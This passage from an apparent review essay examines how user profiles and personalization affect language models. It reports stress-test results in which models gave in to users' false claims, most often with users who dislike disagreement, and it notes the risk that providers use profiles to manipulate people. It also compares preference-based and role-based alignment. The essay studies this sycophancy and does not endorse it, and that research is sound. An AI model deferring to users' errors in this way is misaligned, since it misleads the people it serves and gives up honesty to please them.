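| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A conversation with a user, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A different user's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 |

The profile raised the rate in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The result for a different user's profile shows that simply having a profile didn't cause the increase. However, each message was written for its user, so that user's profile may also have made the claim seem better supported. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in real use.

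Models gave in most often to users who didn't seem open to disagreement. Without a profile, they gave in at an average rate of 34.2% with these users and 14.0% with the most open ones. Someone who dislikes being contradicted may well be more satisfied with an assistant that gives in, so estimating that person's preferences more accurately would make the problem worse.

Other studies find that personalization often, but not always, makes a model agree with a user's errors. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement, except in Llama 4 Scout, and reports no increase from user context in GPT 5.1. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models and found that personalization generally increased emotional validation and deference. But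 models acting as advisers became more willing to challenge the user's assumptions, while models acting as social peers abandoned their positions more often.

People's feedback explains only part of this. In three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. Much of that preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points among users of Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

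### Should models personalize at all?

Gârbacea argues that models should adapt to individual users. Pooled training serves an average user who may not exist, and someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets responses that suit them poorly in all three. Adapting to such people would help them without making anyone else worse off, and would respect their right to define their own values. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. But benchmark scores don't show that users are better off, and the claim that nobody is made worse off fails if the system guesses wrongly about its users, as it could in the college example.

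Critics worry that if every user has a differently behaving model, regulators can't examine them all or hold anyone to a shared standard. Gârbacea replies that only some behaviour needs to vary. Tone, format and level of expertise can adapt freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and facts and safety-critical information should stay the same for everyone. This is a good answer in principle, but the mathematics results show that a request about style can change the facts in the answer. An auditor would have to check for this, for example by sending the same questions with many different profiles.

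A related worry is that personalization will erode people's common understanding of the world. Kirk and colleagues warn that assistants could reinforce their users' biases and divide society into echo chambers. Gârbacea answers that shared models have the opposite fault, citing a 2026 study in which heavy use of a language model increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. The proposed solution is to maximize users' satisfaction while requiring a minimum diversity of viewpoints, which many users might want anyway. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints count, and adding viewpoints can make the answer to a factual question worse.

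Gârbacea is less convincing about manipulation. A provider could use a detailed profile to learn which arguments and emotional appeals will work on a person, then shift that person's preferences towards whatever is profitable. Gârbacea replies that a shared model also manipulates people, by imposing the majority's norms on them. But anyone can inspect a shared default, whereas only the recipient sees a tailored message. Gârbacea's better reply is that users should be able to view, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them, though this works only if the provider discloses all of it.

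### Are preferences the right target?

Both sides of this dispute can accept that satisfying a preference is good for the user if nobody else suffers, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which can't always be compared on one scale. Suppose someone can't decide whether to send a dying friend an honest letter or a comforting one, and would pick each half the time. A Bradley–Terry model gives the letters equal rewards, as it would for someone who was indifferent. Correcting a spelling mistake in the honest letter would lead an indifferent person to prefer it, but someone torn between honesty and comfort might still pick each half the time. A model that gives each letter a single reward can't fit that person's choices, because the corrected letter would need a higher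 reward than the original, but both would need the same reward as the comforting letter.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected. A general assistant would follow the standards for a good assistant instead of maximizing its user's satisfaction. Kelley and Riedl found that personalization had opposite effects on advisers and peers, which fits the idea that roles matter.

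Defenders of preferences reply that people's judgments about what makes a good assistant are evidence a developer has to collect, and that when people disagree, negotiation has to combine their views somehow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the need for a procedure but want one that seeks agreement on standards, not the highest total satisfaction. A good assistant would also presumably be blunt with a user who asked for bluntness, so preferences would still settle many questions within the assistant's role. Gârbacea argues that the instability of preferences calls for better models of them. These replies are persuasive for matters of style, but less so when what people choose isn't good for them.

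*Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who doesn't want to share their real-time location but asks for a way to keep their family updated. A service that automatically sends the user's location on arrival meets the request as worded, but it also builds a record of their movements. If the user also had a serious heart condition, three standards could favour three different answers.

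| Standard | Possible answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What the user chooses | Automatic updates on arrival | Choices and ratings |
| What the user would endorse on reflection | Messages the user writes | Judgments made with full information and time to think |
| What benefits the user | Continuous location sharing | Later effects on health and safety |

The user might refuse continuous sharing even after careful thought, even if it would benefit them, so endorsement and benefit can also differ. Kirk and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that personalization leads to outcomes people would endorse on reflection. Preference training mostly uses the evidence in the first row of the table, which isn't enough to tell when the other two standards conflict with it.

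Li and colleagues try to get closer to reflective preferences by training a model on critiques that check its reasoning for unstated goals and hidden risks. Human evaluators rated its responses 3.92 out of 5 for alignment on average, compared with 3.72 for responses from a model prompted to reason step by step. But language models playing a panel of experts guided the creation of the training data, so the model may learn the panel's idea of what users want. An assistant that can't tell which standard should apply can still mention the record of movements and the medical risk, and leave the decision to the user.
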